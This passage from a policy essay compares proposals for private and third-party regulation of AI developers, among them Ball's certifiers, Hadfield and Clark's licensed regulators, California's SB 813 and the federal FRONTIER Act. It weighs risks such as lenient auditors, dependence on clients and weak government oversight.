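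A private regulator could hold licences in many countries. For facial recognition, one regulator might audit the training data, another might run statistical tests on the results, and a third might put sample cases before a jury-like panel. A country that distrusted such panels could refuse to license the third regulator. A developer could then pick a regulator licensed in every country where it wanted to sell, without those countries having to agree on a common standard.

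This design answers the democratic objection better than Ball's does. An elected government would decide how safe AI must be, and private regulators would work out how to meet that requirement. Under Ball's proposal, the certifiers would write the standards, and the commission would mainly review the certifiers' technical competence. He suggests lawmakers could set specific targets later, once there is more data on harm.

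### From SB 813 to the FRONTIER Act

California's SB 813 was initially close to Ball's proposal but moved far from it as it was redrafted. In its early form, private organisations designated by the attorney general would have certified models, and certification would have been a defence to claims for injury or property damage. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *Multistakeholder regulatory organizations* (2025) called this civil immunity. The drafts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show that the next version only created a presumption that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Later drafts dropped the protection.

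The bill stalled in 2025, and Axios' *Bill spotlight* (2025) reported that Fathom, which backed it, planned to return with a different kind of legal protection. The Assembly passed the final version 67 to 6, according to LegiScan's *Independent verification organizations* (2026), and it became law on 9 September 2026. The bill's author, Senator Jerry McNerney, said California had to lead because Washington was "unable or unwilling" to act, according to MLex's *California legislature approves bill to assess AI safety risks* (2026).

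A state agency now has until 1 January 2028 to set criteria for approving auditors. Developers don't have to hire one, and since an audit counts only as relevant evidence in a lawsuit, the main benefit of getting one may be a better reputation.

Other states have moved cautiously. The Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426* ordered a study, due by 1 November 2026, of whether to license such organisations. Fathom announced that Connecticut's legislature had passed a voluntary pilot in May. Minnesota legislators introduced a licensing bill.

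The most ambitious version is federal. The House Democratic Commission on AI opposed the 269-page June draft by Representatives Obernolte and Trahan within hours, according to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026). In July the two representatives introduced one part of the draft as a separate bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), which was still before a House committee in early September.

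The bill would require the largest developers to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department. This requirement would apply to companies that, over three years, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The verifier would report at least every six months on whether the developer's precautions against catastrophe were adequate. Smaller developers with over $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI spending would need only a yearly audit of whether they followed their own safety frameworks.

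King's *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best* praises the bill for licensing verifiers instead of writing technical standards into law. Industry had complained about aggressive auditing and demands for data in the June draft, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. OpenAI endorsed the bill in September, according to CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026).

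The bill would not have settled the Pentagon dispute. Its definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government, so a verifier could not use this power to object to a lawful autonomous weapon.

### Lenient, dependent or unsupervised

Each of these designs could fail in at least three ways. Developers could choose the most lenient certifier, auditors could depend on the companies they audit, or the government could know too little to supervise either. The table lists the main safeguards.

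| Hazard | Ball | Hadfield and Clark | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping for leniency | If a certifier loses its licence, all its clients lose their legal protection | A private regulator that misses the government's outcomes can lose its licence | The agency can suspend or end an auditor's approval | A verifier can lose its licence if models it verified prove inadequately safe |
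| Dependent auditors | Possible divestment rules and limits on staff from industry | Government audits of results | Pay cannot depend on findings | Conflict-of-interest rules and disclosure of funding |
| Uninformed government | A commission that includes AI experts | Direct measurement of outcomes, and tips from rival regulators | Working groups and annual reports from auditors | Full reports, repeat assessments on demand and a yearly study of the market |

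Ball's safeguard against shopping for a lax certifier is the strongest because it gives developers a reason to avoid one. A developer loses its legal protection if its certifier loses its licence. Suppose a lax certifier would save a developer $10 million a year, and losing legal protection would cost it $500 million. Choosing that certifier would lose the developer money on average if the certifier's chance of losing its licence were above 2% a year. But if most leading developers used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose nearly the whole industry to lawsuits at once, and the commission might be unwilling to do it. Hadfield and Clark suggest capping each regulator's share of the market, which would help here too.

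Under the FRONTIER Act, a developer whose verifier lost its licence would have to find another but would lose no legal protection. The bill does give verifiers a good reason to document problems, because a verifier can keep its licence after a failure if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer ignored.

Judging private regulators by outcomes works well for frequent harms but badly for rare ones. If a regulator were so lax that its clients together had a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, it would still have an 82% chance of a clean record after ten years. A government would therefore have to test for dangerous weaknesses before anybody exploited them. The Center for Democracy and Technology's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) warns that it is still very hard to build evaluations that measure what assessors want to measure.

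None of the designs includes the random assignment and central payment that made auditors more truthful in Gujarat. A ban on paying for favourable findings, as in SB 813, is useful but limited, because an auditor with a fixed fee still wants the client to hire it again. The problem is worse in a small market. If six developers needed verifiers and three firms shared the work equally, a firm that lost one client would lose half its income.

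Some industry proposals differ on this point. Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* reports that Anthropic proposed pooling funding for evaluators and adding safeguards to stop developers from seeking out lenient ones. OpenAI's June blueprint would have let developers hire their own auditors, who would not have needed a government licence.

The FRONTIER Act would do the most to keep the government informed. A verifier would send each report to the Commerce Department and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not ask for changes to the final report before officials saw it. The department could also order another assessment to check a finding, but this would work like the rechecks in Gujarat only if officials knew enough to order one. Germer (2026) argues in *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI* that without records made at the time and truly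 independent verification, oversight begins too late.

The bill would also protect verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over a catastrophe, except those for death or serious injury caused by wilful misconduct. Even then, victims could not demand documents until the court had dealt with any early motion to dismiss. This immunity may be necessary to persuade small firms to enter the market, since one claim could bankrupt them. But it removes a way for the public to learn of a careless audit.

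To bring in expertise, SB 813 instead requires the agency's working groups to include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers can point out things officials would otherwise miss, but they can also steer the criteria towards what their employers already do.

### Bringing in the customers

These proposals mostly check developers, whereas most usage rules bind customers. The FRONTIER Act would make developers publish the general restrictions on their models, but it would not require audits of how developers enforce those restrictions. Ball lists monitoring for illicit requests among the safeguards that a governance system might encourage. Such monitoring should probably be a condition of certification in his design, because the developer would no longer have to fear lawsuits over what its customers did.

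An outside auditor bound by strict confidentiality could sample unflagged conversations in the developer's place and deliberately break the rules from test accounts. The auditor could then publish how many violations the developer missed and how often it punished innocent customers, neither of which is public now.

For conduct outside the developer's servers, the auditor would have to visit the deployer. Suppose the Denver landlord's screening firm skips human review for one application in ten. An auditor who checked 30 randomly chosen files, and could tell from each whether a review had taken place, would very probably catch it:

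*chance of missing every violation = 0.9³⁰ ≈ 4%*

Hadfield and Clark's model could allow such visits, because it covers companies that use AI as well as those that build it. Colorado could set a required outcome, such as having a qualified person review 99% of rejected applications, and require screening firms to hire a licensed regulator. One regulator might inspect a firm's logs, while another might send in fictitious applicants. A developer could demand the same by contract, but it might lose the firm as a customer to a rival that didn't.

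Customers who lose their accounts would need a right of appeal to someone other than the developer. About 356,000 of the appeals against Anthropic's bans in the first half of 2026 did not lead to reinstatement in that period. If one in a hundred went to outside review and each took an hour, four full-time staff could handle them. The European Union's Digital Services Act already lets users of online platforms take disputes to certified outside bodies, whose decisions are not binding. Rejected tenants would need a separate complaints procedure, since their complaint is that the developer took no action.

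Developers could also report banned customers to one another, so that a fraudster who lost one account could not open another elsewhere. Ball points out that sharing safety information between competitors risks breaking antitrust law, and that a government or private intermediary could handle it instead. A shared list would make mistakes more serious, because one false accusation could shut an honest business out of every leading model. The intermediary should accept only reports of serious, documented violations and let each developer decide for itself how to respond. It should also let people see and challenge their entries, as American credit bureaus must.

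Such measures would do little about open-weight models. Ball considers having chips check for misuse, but warns that this would put a security flaw in advanced AI hardware and perhaps let the government spy on all AI computing. A state that wants a person to check a downloaded model's rankings can more easily impose that duty directly on the landlord or the screening firm.
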